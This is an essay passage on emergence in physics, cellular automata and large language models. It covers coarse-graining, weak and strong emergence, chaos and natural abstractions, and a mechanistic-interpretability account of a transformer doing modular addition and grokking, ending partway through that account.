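# Emergence in Layered Systems and in Large Neural Networks

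## Levels of description and the meanings of emergence

A system of many parts shows emergence when it has properties or behaviour that the parts do not have on their own. Physicists use the word for magnetism and superconductivity, biologists for flocks, and philosophers for the mind. Since 2022, machine learning researchers have also used it for abilities, such as arithmetic, that large language models (the neural networks behind chatbots) seem to acquire suddenly at larger sizes. This newer meaning differs from the older one, but both depend on the idea that the same system can be described in several ways.

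### One gas, two descriptions

A litre of air at room temperature holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A physicist can describe the air by listing the position and momentum of each one, or by giving its volume, pressure and temperature. A *level of description* is a choice of which variables to use. The finer of two levels is called *micro* and the coarser *macro*. These labels are relative, so a cell is macro relative to its molecules but micro relative to the animal it belongs to.

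The average kinetic energy of the air's molecules fully determines its temperature, though no single molecule has a temperature. A *coarse-graining* is a rule that maps many detailed states to one summary, such as a temperature. The summary is useful because it helps predict what the air will do. Halving the air's volume at a constant temperature doubles its pressure, whatever the individual molecules are doing. An *effective theory* is a set of laws that make predictions using macro variables alone. These variables *screen off* the micro details, which means that the positions of the molecules add nothing useful about the pressure for someone who already knows the temperature and volume.

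Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, turn this into a formal condition. Let *a* be a micro state, E the law that carries it forward one step in time, Φ the map from micro states to macro states, and F the macro law. The macro theory emerges from the micro theory if

Φ(E(a)) = F(Φ(a)).

The condition is that letting the molecules move and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then applying the macro law. The match may be approximate, and it may hold only in a limited domain (fluid mechanics needs a large number of particles). Most ways of discarding information fail this test. For example, if we keep the particles' positions but discard their momenta, we can't work out where the particles go next. The condition deliberately leaves out surprise, because surprise depends on the observer.

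### The levels of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token* of a text, which is a word or a piece of a word. At its finest level, the model consists of numbers. The *weights*, of which a large model has billions, are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting values are the *activations*, which change with the text being processed. The nonlinear function matters because, as Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, any number of purely linear layers would collapse into a single layer.

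One level up, researchers group these components by what they do. Most language models are transformers, which contain many *attention heads*, parts that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. A *circuit* is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as spotting a repeated phrase and copying what followed it the first time. The next level is the model's output. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, software picks one, usually with some deliberate randomness, and the process repeats until the text is complete. The top level is the benchmark score, such as the share of a thousand arithmetic problems that the model answers correctly.

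A score discards so much detail that two models can both get 80% while working quite differently inside. Unlike a temperature, a score is not guaranteed to belong to an effective theory or to predict anything beyond the test that produced it.

*Training* is the process that sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The *pretraining loss* is the model's average error at this task. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, including the starting weights. Havlík cites experiments by Summers and Dinneen (2021)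 in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could matter as much as redrawing all the starting weights.

A *scaling law* is a smooth formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. It is usually a power law, in the simplest case L = (N₀/N)^α, where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If α were 0.1, every tenfold increase in size would multiply the loss by about 0.79. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found such trends spanning more than six orders of magnitude, while noting that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero. So at least one macro quantity of a language model varies almost as regularly as the pressure of a gas, although scores on particular tasks have often looked much less regular.

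### Two uses of one word

The classic text on emergence in physics is *More Is Different*, a short article by the condensed-matter physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

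Anderson's examples concern symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The nitrogen tunnels through the base and turns the pyramid inside out some 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second, so the molecule has no lasting orientation, as the symmetry of the laws would suggest. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, nobody had observed inversion at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms made by a living organism keeps its handedness. The same laws govern all these molecules, but for the large one their symmetry is no longer a useful guide to its behavior. Knowing the laws also doesn't guarantee an explanation. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they managed to explain it.

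In *Emergence* (2025), a long review, the physicist Ross McKenzie tries to organize what has been written since. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty, so a property of the whole is emergent if the individual parts lack it. The shininess of gold is emergent because a single gold atom is not shiny. Mass and volume are not emergent because they merely add up. Writers have associated a dozen other features with emergence, including discontinuity and unpredictability, but in McKenzie's view nobody has established whether these are necessary or sufficient for novelty.

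An abrupt change is a poor guide to emergence. Water's density jumps when it boils, yet liquid and gas differ only in degree, and a suitable path of pressures and temperatures turns one into the other without a jump. Glasses, by contrast, acquire their new character smoothly as they cool. Unpredictability is also an imperfect guide. Most new states of matter surprised physicists, but theorists predicted a few, including topological insulators (materials that insulate inside and conduct at the surface).

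The philosopher David Chalmers (2002) objects in *Varieties of Emergence* that defining emergence as novelty is far too broad, since filing cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack. The objection also applies to neural networks. No single artificial neuron can write a sentence, so by this definition any model that can write one has an emergent ability, however small the model and however gradually it acquired the ability.

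The machine-learning use of the term goes back to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. They cited Anderson, but defined an *emergent ability* as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, collects this and other definitions from around 100 papers. Most of those papers equate emergence with an abrupt appearance, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell; some other researchers apply the word to any ability the model was not explicitly trained for. Anderson compared a whole with its parts, whereas Wei and colleagues compared a large system with a smaller one of the same kind and looked for a departure from the trend in smaller models. Krakauer and colleagues object that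 emergence in complexity science does not require a jump, only a new, more compact description that still allows prediction.

Havlík argues for the same side with a hypothetical. If engineers had only ever built very large models, the models would still have all the same abilities, but nobody would have seen any of them appear, and nobody could call them emergent under the 2022 definition. The argument seems right about what an ability is. It does not address the practical question of whether anyone can foresee what the next, larger model will be able to do, which matters whatever people call it.

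### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers divide the older notion according to how the whole follows from the parts. Mark Bedau calls a macro state *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the rules governing the parts and the conditions acting on them, but only by simulating the intermediate steps. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One five-cell pattern, the glider, moves diagonally by one cell every four steps. Another, the R pentomino, spreads outward and scatters debris. Nobody knows a formula for whether it will grow for ever, but people have run it and found that after 1,103 steps it settles into stable remnants and departing gliders.

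An equation can give a single planet's position around its star a thousand orbits from now without tracing the orbits in between, whereas the Game of Life has to be run. Bedau insists that this difference has nothing to do with human limits, since even an ideal calculator would have to run the game, though it would do so faster than any person.

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that this definition is too generous and that the macro states must also be compressible, meaning that they have a description shorter than a full listing. Otherwise a stream of patternless digits would count as emergent merely because someone had to compute it step by step. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) ties emergence to the observer's computing power. An observer with enough computing power can predict the Game of Life by brute force from the birth-and-death rule alone. An observer with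 less has to learn a richer theory that includes gliders and what happens when they collide.

Chalmers calls a phenomenon *strongly emergent* if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces a similar criterion to the British philosopher C. D. Broad in 1925. Chalmers accepts exactly one clear case, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, physics needs additional basic laws linking brain states to experience.

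Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and useless to working scientists. Carroll and Parola argue against it on the grounds that a micro theory makes definite predictions about any collection of its parts. If those predictions are right, the macro behaviour follows from them, and if they are wrong, the micro theory was mistaken or incomplete. Most scientists seem content with this, and *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) reports that in scientific practice the word almost always means weak emergence. Ellis, however, defends strong emergence even in ordinary solids in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020). In McKenzie's summary, Ellis's argument is that microscopic explanations of such materials often rely on macroscopic concepts that are foreign to the microscopic theory. That may show how physicists reason, but it is weaker evidence that the macro behaviour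 cannot in principle be deduced from the micro theory.

Carroll and Parola also offer a finer classification, which sorts cases by how the macro description relates to the micro one.

| Type | What it requires | Example | Traditional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The two laws agree under the map; the micro theory need not have separate parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics | Weak |
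| 1a, local and direct | Each macro part consists of particular neighbouring micro parts, and a short formula gives the map | Density and pressure of a fluid | Weak |
| 1b, local and incompressible | As in 1a, but the map has no short formula | Gliders in the Game of Life | Weak |
| 2, nonlocal | Macro quantities or interactions that are not local at the micro level | Mental states; a treaty between countries | Weak |
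| 3, augmented | The macro theory has variables that the micro state does not determine | Consciousness, on some theories | Close to strong |

### What is at issue for neural networks

For the behaviour of neural networks, strong emergence is hardly a live option. Every step is arithmetic. With fixed weights and no deliberate randomness, the same input in theory gives the same output, and anyone who has the weights can compute it. In practice tiny rounding differences between runs can intrude, but these too are events in the hardware, with nothing irreducible about them. Chalmers counted neural networks among the systems whose high-level behaviour is deducible from the low level, perhaps with great difficulty. (Whether a network could be conscious is another matter.)

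Weak emergence is the serious candidate, and Havlík argues for it on the grounds that the only way to find out what a network will be able to do is to train it. Deriving the next token from finished weights takes one pass of arithmetic through the network. Deriving the finished model's abilities from an untrained network and a mass of text takes vastly longer, and the "simulation" in that case is the training run.

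Still, Bedau's "only by simulation" is a strict condition. Nobody has proved that training has no shortcut, and one already exists for the loss, since a scaling law can estimate a large model's loss before anyone trains it. Havlík goes further and calls the micro and macro levels of a network irreducible to each other, but his evidence shows only that deriving one from the other is very hard. If some abilities do turn out to be weakly emergent, they will probably resemble gliders or mental states more than the pressure of a gas, because no known short formula identifies which settings of a network's billions of weights let it add.

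Any ability that seems to appear suddenly as models grow then raises two questions. The first is whether something that looks simple from outside, such as adding two numbers, can rest on complex processes inside. The second is whether the sudden appearance is real or comes from the way people test and score the models. The answers are independent. A skill could improve smoothly with size and still depend on complex processes, and a dramatic jump could come only from strict scoring of answers that were steadily improving.

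## How chaotic parts can produce a simple whole

Simple behaviour can rest on complicated activity, as it does in a gas, where each molecule collides with others billions of times a second. John Wentworth, a researcher who studies how broad concepts relate to physical detail, starts from the example of billiard balls and argues that this disorder is part of the reason so few macro variables are enough to predict what the gas will do.

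### Billiards and lost digits

Balls of radius R sit in a row on a table, with their centres a distance L apart, and lose no energy to friction or in collisions. A player shoots the first ball down the row, but the aim is off by a tiny angle Δθ. When the ball reaches the second one, it is off to one side by about LΔθ, so it strikes off-centre. The centres of two touching balls are 2R apart, so the second ball departs at an angle of about LΔθ/(2R). Each later collision multiplies the error by about L/(2R) in the same way, so after n collisions it has reached (L/2R)ⁿ Δθ.

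With L = 30 cm and R = 3 cm, the error grows by a factor of 5 at each collision. Suppose the player aims to within a millionth of a radian, or a millimetre at a distance of a kilometre. After four collisions the error is still under a thousandth of a radian. After eight it is 0.39 radians, or 22 degrees, and the ball's path passes more than 11 cm from the next ball's centre. The balls touch only if their centres come within 6 cm, so the ninth collision never happens. (A more careful calculation gives a factor of L/(2R) − 1, or 4, which delays the miss by one collision.) Aiming a thousand times more accurately would add only four or five more collisions.

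*Chaos* is this exponential growth of small differences in a system's starting state. It doesn't need a special arrangement, and balls that meet at random angles amplify errors even faster than the tidy row does. Almost any convex reflector, including the pegs on a pegboard, makes neighbouring paths diverge, according to Wolfram Science, the online home of Stephen Wolfram's work on simple programs. According to Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), even a player who placed the ball with atomic precision could predict its motion to the nearest centimetre for fewer than 12 bounces.

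Exponential growth in an error does not by itself ruin a forecast, as one of Wentworth's readers pointed out. Suppose a biologist counts a culture of 1,000 cells to within 1%, and the culture doubles every hour. After ten hours the forecast may be off by about 10,000 cells, but the population has grown by the same factor, so the error is still 1%. A ball's direction, however, can only lie between 0 and 360 degrees, so a growing error soon covers every possible direction.

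Some facts about the table do stay predictable. Collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total, so a player who knows the total energy to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% after a thousand collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table also stay the same. The total momentum, however, changes every time a ball bounces off a cushion.

The laws of motion here are deterministic and reversible, so they cannot destroy information, yet the player ends up knowing almost nothing about where the balls are. This happens because an angle is a real number with endless digits, and a measurement supplies only the first few. Aiming to within a millionth of a radian fixes about 20 binary digits. Multiplying by 5 shifts the digits forward by a little over two places, so each collision uses up two or three known digits and makes the motion depend on unknown ones.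 After eight or nine collisions, no known digits are left.

The player's original knowledge is still true of the table, but it now describes how the leading digits relate to digits that nobody has measured. Wentworth compares this to flipping two coins in secret and announcing only that they match, which tells the listener nothing about how either coin landed. The total energy never gets mixed up with the unmeasured digits, so it can still be forecast.

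Whether a quantity can be predicted therefore depends on how many unknown details affect it. Wentworth's later post *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* illustrates this with a function that takes a million bits and returns one, where a coin flip has set the output for each possible input. Someone who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits still faces 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, about a quadrillion. Almost exactly half of those give an output of 1, so this person has less than 10⁻¹⁵ of a bit of information about the answer. Nearly every function with many inputs is like this. A total is one of the rare functions that can still be estimated when a few inputs are missing. Leaving 50 balls out of a million hardly changes the total energy.

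### The state variables of a gas

Gas molecules in a box behave much like the balls on the table, but collide far more often. Restating Wentworth's argument, Nate Soares imagines numbering the particles and trying to predict the velocity of particle 57 after a long time. Someone with precise enough data and enough computing power could do it, but anyone else can do no better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. This is a bell-shaped spread of velocities whose width depends only on the average energy per particle and the particle's mass.

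For a given kind of gas, the energy E, the number of particles N and the volume V therefore contain all the information useful for a forecast. They are equivalent to the familiar state variables. In a gas of single atoms, such as helium, the temperature is 2E/(3Nk), where k is Boltzmann's constant, and the pressure is 2E/(3V).

Wentworth (2025) claims in *The Plan* that these three numbers summarise the gas for any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent. Every real observer starts with some uncertainty, and the collisions amplify it until the observer can predict only the conserved quantities. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes the average energy as a summary of "all and only" the relevant information about an isolated gas.

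A conserved quantity can still be useless as a summary. Suppose a system's laws never let the number of 1s among its million bits change between odd and even. Someone who had read every bit except one would still have no idea whether the number was odd or even. Energy is different because a modest sample of the molecules gives a good estimate of the average for the whole box. *The Plan* therefore requires more than conservation. Many separate parts of the system must reveal roughly the same summary, and an observer who knows the summary must learn nothing more about one part by examining another.

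Chaos explains why details other than the temperature stop mattering. The temperature itself stays steady because it is an average over many molecules, which has little to do with chaos. *What is emergence, after all?* gives the relative fluctuation of a temperature as about 1/√N, where N is the number of molecules. This is 10% for a hundred molecules, which makes their temperature a rather vague notion, but only about 6 × 10⁻¹² for the 2.5 × 10²² molecules in the litre of air.

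A conserved quantity meets Carroll and Parola's condition for a macro theory most easily, because its macro law is just that the quantity stays constant. Most interesting macro laws describe change, but for these Wentworth acknowledges a gap: the theory in *The Plan* may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, but it gives little guidance on how to find the law itself. Finding the law is easier in a world small enough to check every case.

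### An exact test in a row of cells

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all change together, one step at a time, according to a single rule. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional example. The simplest automata consist of one row of cells, each black or white, in which a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 *elementary* rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight results as a binary number, starting with the result for three black cells and ending with the result for three white ones. Rule 128 is 10000000 in binary, which means a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now.

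Wolfram also sorted automata into four classes. Class 1 automata settle into a steady state, whatever the starting row. Class 2 automata end up in repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 automata produce patterns that look random, and class 4 automata produce small structures that travel across a regular background and interact in complicated ways. The sorting is partly a matter of judgement, and researchers still haven't agreed on a replacement.

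Wolfram conjectured that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find out what one will look like after a million steps is to run it for a million steps or do an equally long computation. This is close to Bedau's idea of weak emergence, and it limits prediction in a different way from chaos. Forecasts of billiard balls fail because the starting positions aren't known to enough digits, whereas an irreducible automaton has no shortcut even when the colour of every cell is known. Wolfram suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature, which would explain why physicists find complex systems so hard to model. If that were the whole story, physicists would have little reason to look for theories of these systems instead of simulating them.

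Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that this assumes someone wants to predict every detail, which physicists rarely do. They examined whether complex automata have simpler descriptions at a larger scale, and gave the full account two years later in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

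Their method cuts the row into blocks of N cells. A *projection* P then replaces each block with a single cell, and this is the step that throws information away. For an automaton A, they looked for a projection and a second automaton B such that

P f_A^T a = f_B P a

for every possible starting row a. Here f_A^T means applying A's rule T times, and f_B means applying B's rule once. This is Carroll and Parola's condition again, with P as the summary and B as the macro law. In their construction T equals N, so a block of three cells goes with a jump of three steps. If the two sides agree for one jump, they agree for any number of jumps, and anyone who only wants the coarse picture can run B and forget about A.

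Israeli and Goldenfeld required an exact match for every starting row. This requirement is hard to avoid with automata, because two cells either have the same colour or they don't. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) proposes a general framework for both exact and approximate matches.

Rule 128, which makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier, illustrates the search. The cells are grouped into blocks of two, and P makes a block black only if both its cells are black. In a row of three blocks, the left cell of the middle block is black after two steps only if the first five of the six cells started black, and the right cell only if the last five did. The middle block is therefore black after two steps only if all three blocks started black. So the blocks also follow rule 128, taking one step for every two steps of the original cells.

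For example, if black is written as 1 and the starting blocks are 11, 11 and 10, the middle block becomes 10 after two steps, and P turns it white. Applying P first gives black, black and white, and rule 128 then turns the middle cell white too.

Most other projections fail. An observer can propose any projection, but the automaton's rule determines whether it works. Suppose P made a block black if *at least one* of its cells was black. The starting blocks 11, 11, 11 and 10, 10, 10 would then both become three black cells. After two steps, the first row has a black middle block and the second has a white one. The same coarse row would lead to two different outcomes, so no coarse rule could exist for this projection.

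### What the search found

Rule 128 is in class 1, so it was simple to begin with, but rule 146 produces patterns that look random. It makes a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is the only black cell of the three. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and made a block black only if all three of its cells were black. The resulting coarse automaton is rule 128. Wide solid black regions in rule 146 shrink from their edges at a constant rate amid the apparent noise, and rule 128 predicts this exactly.

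This looks very much like what happens in the gas. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced a three-cell segment of a starting row for rule 146 with another that P also turns white. The differences between the two histories spread without limit in space and time, but their projections stayed identical.

Other coarse-grainings discard only details that would soon disappear. In rule 146, with blocks of six cells, some pairs of blocks differ in ways that disappear after a few steps. Merging these pairs reduces the 64 possible blocks to 62, so the coarse description is fully accurate but hardly smaller. With blocks of eleven cells, one can remove 652 of the 2,048 states, but the resulting automaton is still as complex as the original.

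Rule 184 has a more familiar kind of summary. If black cells are cars and white cells are empty road, each car moves one cell to the right when the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and kept only the number of cars in each block. The resulting three-colour automaton describes empty road, flowing traffic and jams, with some blurring at the edges of the jams, but no longer tracks each car's position within its block.

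In all, they coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of every class. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions of each that come from swapping left with right or black with white. They could not tell whether the cause was a fundamental obstacle or slow computers. A block of N cells can be projected onto two colours in 2^(2^N) − 2 ways, leaving out the two that make everything the same colour. That gives 65,534 projections for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a search that abandons a partial projection as soon as it breaks the condition. On an ordinary laptop, they examined every pair of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six, but none for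 the 16 remaining rules, whose status they left open.

Rule 110 shows why the figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds. The rule belongs to class 4 and is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Some questions about its future are therefore undecidable, so no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Yet it has a simple coarse-graining, because the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of five cells, made 01010 black and every other block white, and got rule 0, in which every cell turns white after one step and stays white. This prediction is correct and permanent, but it covers only the absence of one pattern.

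Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik. When its cells are grouped in blocks of two, it reduces to a four-colour automaton in which every cell keeps its colour. The coarse version tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original and leaves out the complicated activity around them. Albert and Culik had left parts of the rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them with a rule that leaves the cell unchanged, which probably made lasting structures easier to find. Even so, a system can be irreducible in full detail while parts of its behaviour are easy to predict. They concluded that irreducibility is "not a good measure of physical complexity."

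### Why large-scale rules tend to be simple

Israeli and Goldenfeld had expected coarse-grainings to be rare, because a projection must satisfy far more constraints than it has free choices. They found many, and their explanation is that large-scale rules contain very little information. A rule for blocks of four cells needs a table of 4,096 entries with four bits each, or 16,384 bits, but a short program can generate the entire table from the eight bits of the original rule. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided this length by the length of the data. For this table the ratio is about 8/16,384, or 1/2,048, ignoring the fixed length of the program, and it shrinks towards zero as the blocks get larger. A table with so much repetition offers many chances for a projection to work.

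A comparison with random rules supports this well. With blocks of two, Israeli and Goldenfeld could project about a third of the elementary rules onto two colours. The two-cell version of an elementary rule is an automaton with four colours, so they also tried to project randomly chosen four-colour automata onto two colours, and succeeded with about one in 16 million. They then generated random rules while limiting how much information each could contain, and the share they could project rose towards 100% as the limit fell. The trend persisted when they required the projection to send equal numbers of states to black and to white, which excludes tricks like the one with 01010. Many of the rules they could project behaved in complex ways, so the result is not limited to automata with simple behaviour.

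They had no proof, but they had good evidence that *some* projection almost always exists once the blocks are large enough. That projection may be no more informative than the missing pattern in rule 110. A short rule does not guarantee simple behaviour either, since rule 110 fits into eight bits and can compute anything. Still, in the transitions they mapped between elementary rules, coarse-graining either reduced a rule's complexity or left it the same.

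### When the larger scale is still chaotic

Chaos does not always cancel out at higher levels, as weather shows. Once the temperature, pressure and wind at each place are known, details about individual molecules add very little to a forecast, and meteorologists use those variables alone. But the equations that connect the variables are also chaotic, so small errors in today's measurements spoil a detailed forecast within a couple of weeks.

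Describing the weather also takes far more than three numbers, even though air is a gas, because three numbers are enough only for a gas that has had time to even out. Energy and air can only pass between neighboring regions, so differences across something as large as the atmosphere last for days. Which details are lost depends on how far ahead one looks. Collisions erase the traces of a single molecule's past motion in a tiny fraction of a second, while the winds take weeks to erase today's pattern of storms. Neither process noticeably affects the Earth's orbit, which astronomers can predict far into the future, although planetary orbits are also chaotic over millions of years.

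Some automata get no simpler at any scale. Rule 150 makes a cell black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours were black in the previous row. Changing a single cell in the starting row creates differences that spread outward for ever. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that coarse-graining rule 150 gives rule 150 again, so the coarse version is exactly as sensitive to such changes.

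Wentworth concedes that chaos also doesn't guarantee a small surviving summary. A mole of gas has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and if chaos wiped out only ten million variables, the remaining summary would be too large to use. People have observed that real summaries tend to be much shorter, but the argument from chaos doesn't prove that they must be. When a reader asked what a system with no useful summary would be like, Wentworth answered that every piece of information about it would stay relevant to every prediction. Rule 240 comes close to this, because each cell copies its left neighbour, so the whole pattern moves one cell to the right at each step and all its information stays relevant.

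Other readers doubted that the account covers the concepts people actually use. It applies more easily to the weight of a sheet of paper than to whether the text on it is surreal, or accurate about an ancient event that left no other trace. The accuracy of such a text may make no predictable physical difference to anything. Wentworth agreed that chaos in physical systems does not produce all human abstractions, and instead defended the more general claim that an abstraction summarises whatever information is relevant "far away", for some suitable sense of far. A word like "accurate" would then describe the match between a person's model and the world, which adds further complications.

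Another reader pointed out that some details don't average out when people are involved. Genes are copied almost exactly for generations, and someone who wants to keep an object can lock it in a house. Wentworth replied that genes and agency are good abstractions too, because an abstraction can summarise a small part of a system as well as the whole. That seems right about genes. But each of these replies broadens the theory a little more, and if "far away" can mean whatever a given concept requires, we can't use the theory to predict much about which concepts to expect. The gas argument is convincing partly because "far away" can only mean later in time.

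### Who chooses the summary?

Wentworth treats the summary of a gas as a fact about the gas. Critics reply that somebody has to choose a coarse-graining first, and their best example is entropy. Boltzmann's definition counts the micro states that fit a macro description. Since positions and momenta vary continuously, there are infinitely many, so a physicist has to divide them into small cells before counting. Classical mechanics doesn't determine the size of the cells. Quantum mechanics suggests a size, but it doesn't settle which macro variables to use. Another version of entropy skips the division and uses the exact probabilities of the micro states. In an isolated system that entropy never changes, so the increase described by the second law appears only in a coarse description. Observers with different instruments or interests might therefore end up with different variables.

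*What Is a Macrostate?* (Shalizi and Moore) rejects the idea that this makes macro descriptions purely subjective. If entropy measured only a person's ignorance, they write, then "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it", which is absurd. They find it equally problematic to call macro descriptions purely objective. There would then be only one correct level of description, yet physicists successfully describe the same fluid both by its overall temperature and by the density and flow at each point.

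The proposal starts with whatever the observer can measure. Two past records of measurements count as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all future measurements. Although the choice of measurements depends on the observer, the system determines which records are equivalent. Grouping equivalent records produces the coarsest description that loses no predictive information. For instance, someone who watches only the position of a pendulum cannot tell from one glance at its lowest point which way it is about to swing. Two glances in quick succession show the direction, so the observer ends up keeping track of velocity as well, even if it was never of any interest.

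Israeli and Goldenfeld come to the same view about their automata. They ask whether the observer or the system determines a coarse description, and answer that "it is both". The rule fixes which projections work, and observers choose among them according to what they care about.

Wentworth responds to a related worry, that everything depends on how one divides the world into variables, by arguing that physics strongly favours some divisions. Influences pass between neighbouring places, so it makes much more sense to use variables that each describe one place than to blend the states of five scattered regions into one number. This narrows the choice, and for a gas left alone in a box, energy, particle number and volume may be close to the only sensible variables. But locality can't always reduce the options to one. Every block in Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata is local, yet rule 146 has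 at least two valid descriptions. One uses two colours and suits people who care about wide black regions, while the other uses 62 colours and suits people who want to keep nearly everything.

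## What lies beneath simple skills in neural networks

A trained network is easier to study than a gas in one respect, because researchers can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and run the network again to see what happens. The hard part is finding a summary of those numbers that explains what the network does. This work is called *mechanistic interpretability*, and addition is a favourite test case because it is easy to define and its answers are easy to check.

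### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer only to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like addition on a clock with 113 hours, where one subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network received each number from 0 to 112 as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It had one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems.

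The researchers then worked out the network's method from its trained weights. The network turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. If *k* is 1, adding 1 to a number adds a 113th of a full turn to its angle. The network can then add two numbers by adding their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the start, it doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113 when the sum reaches 113 or more.

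The network holds an angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't just add the two angles. It needs the school identities

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

The attention heads and neurons supply the products. The last stage gives every candidate answer *c* a score, with a third identity of the same kind:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*).

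The values cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed for each *c*, so the weights can store them. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, including zero. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when *c* is the correct answer.

One such wave would be enough in theory, but the best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, barely below the correct answer's 1. The network adds up five waves, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five peak at the correct answer, but elsewhere their peaks mostly don't line up. If the waves had equal heights, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 away, would score about 2.6.

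The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The five waves explain 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with the fitted waves, the loss on unseen problems fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the scores that the waves leave out was making the predictions slightly worse. Deleting any one of the five waves made the network clearly worse, while deleting other frequencies did no damage. Each wave has a cosine part and a sine part, which makes ten directions in the space of neuron activations. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

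The waves therefore work as an effective theory of the network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that the same method is also found outside transformers, in a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time and carries an internal state forward.

### Grokking

The network soon got every training problem right but still did poorly on problems it had not seen. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training problems), its accuracy on unseen problems rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had described this kind of late, sharp improvement in 2022 and named it *grokking*.

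Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the five waves to investigate the jump. They saved checkpoints throughout training and measured two kinds of loss. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five waves are kept in the output, so it measures how well the new method works on its own. The *excluded loss* is measured on the training problems with the five waves removed, and mostly reflects how well the network has memorised the answers.

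For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised answers without using the waves. From then until epoch 9,400, the ordinary losses on both training and unseen problems hardly changed, but the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose because the network was shifting from memorised answers to waves. Performance on unseen problems improved sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorised answers disappeared.

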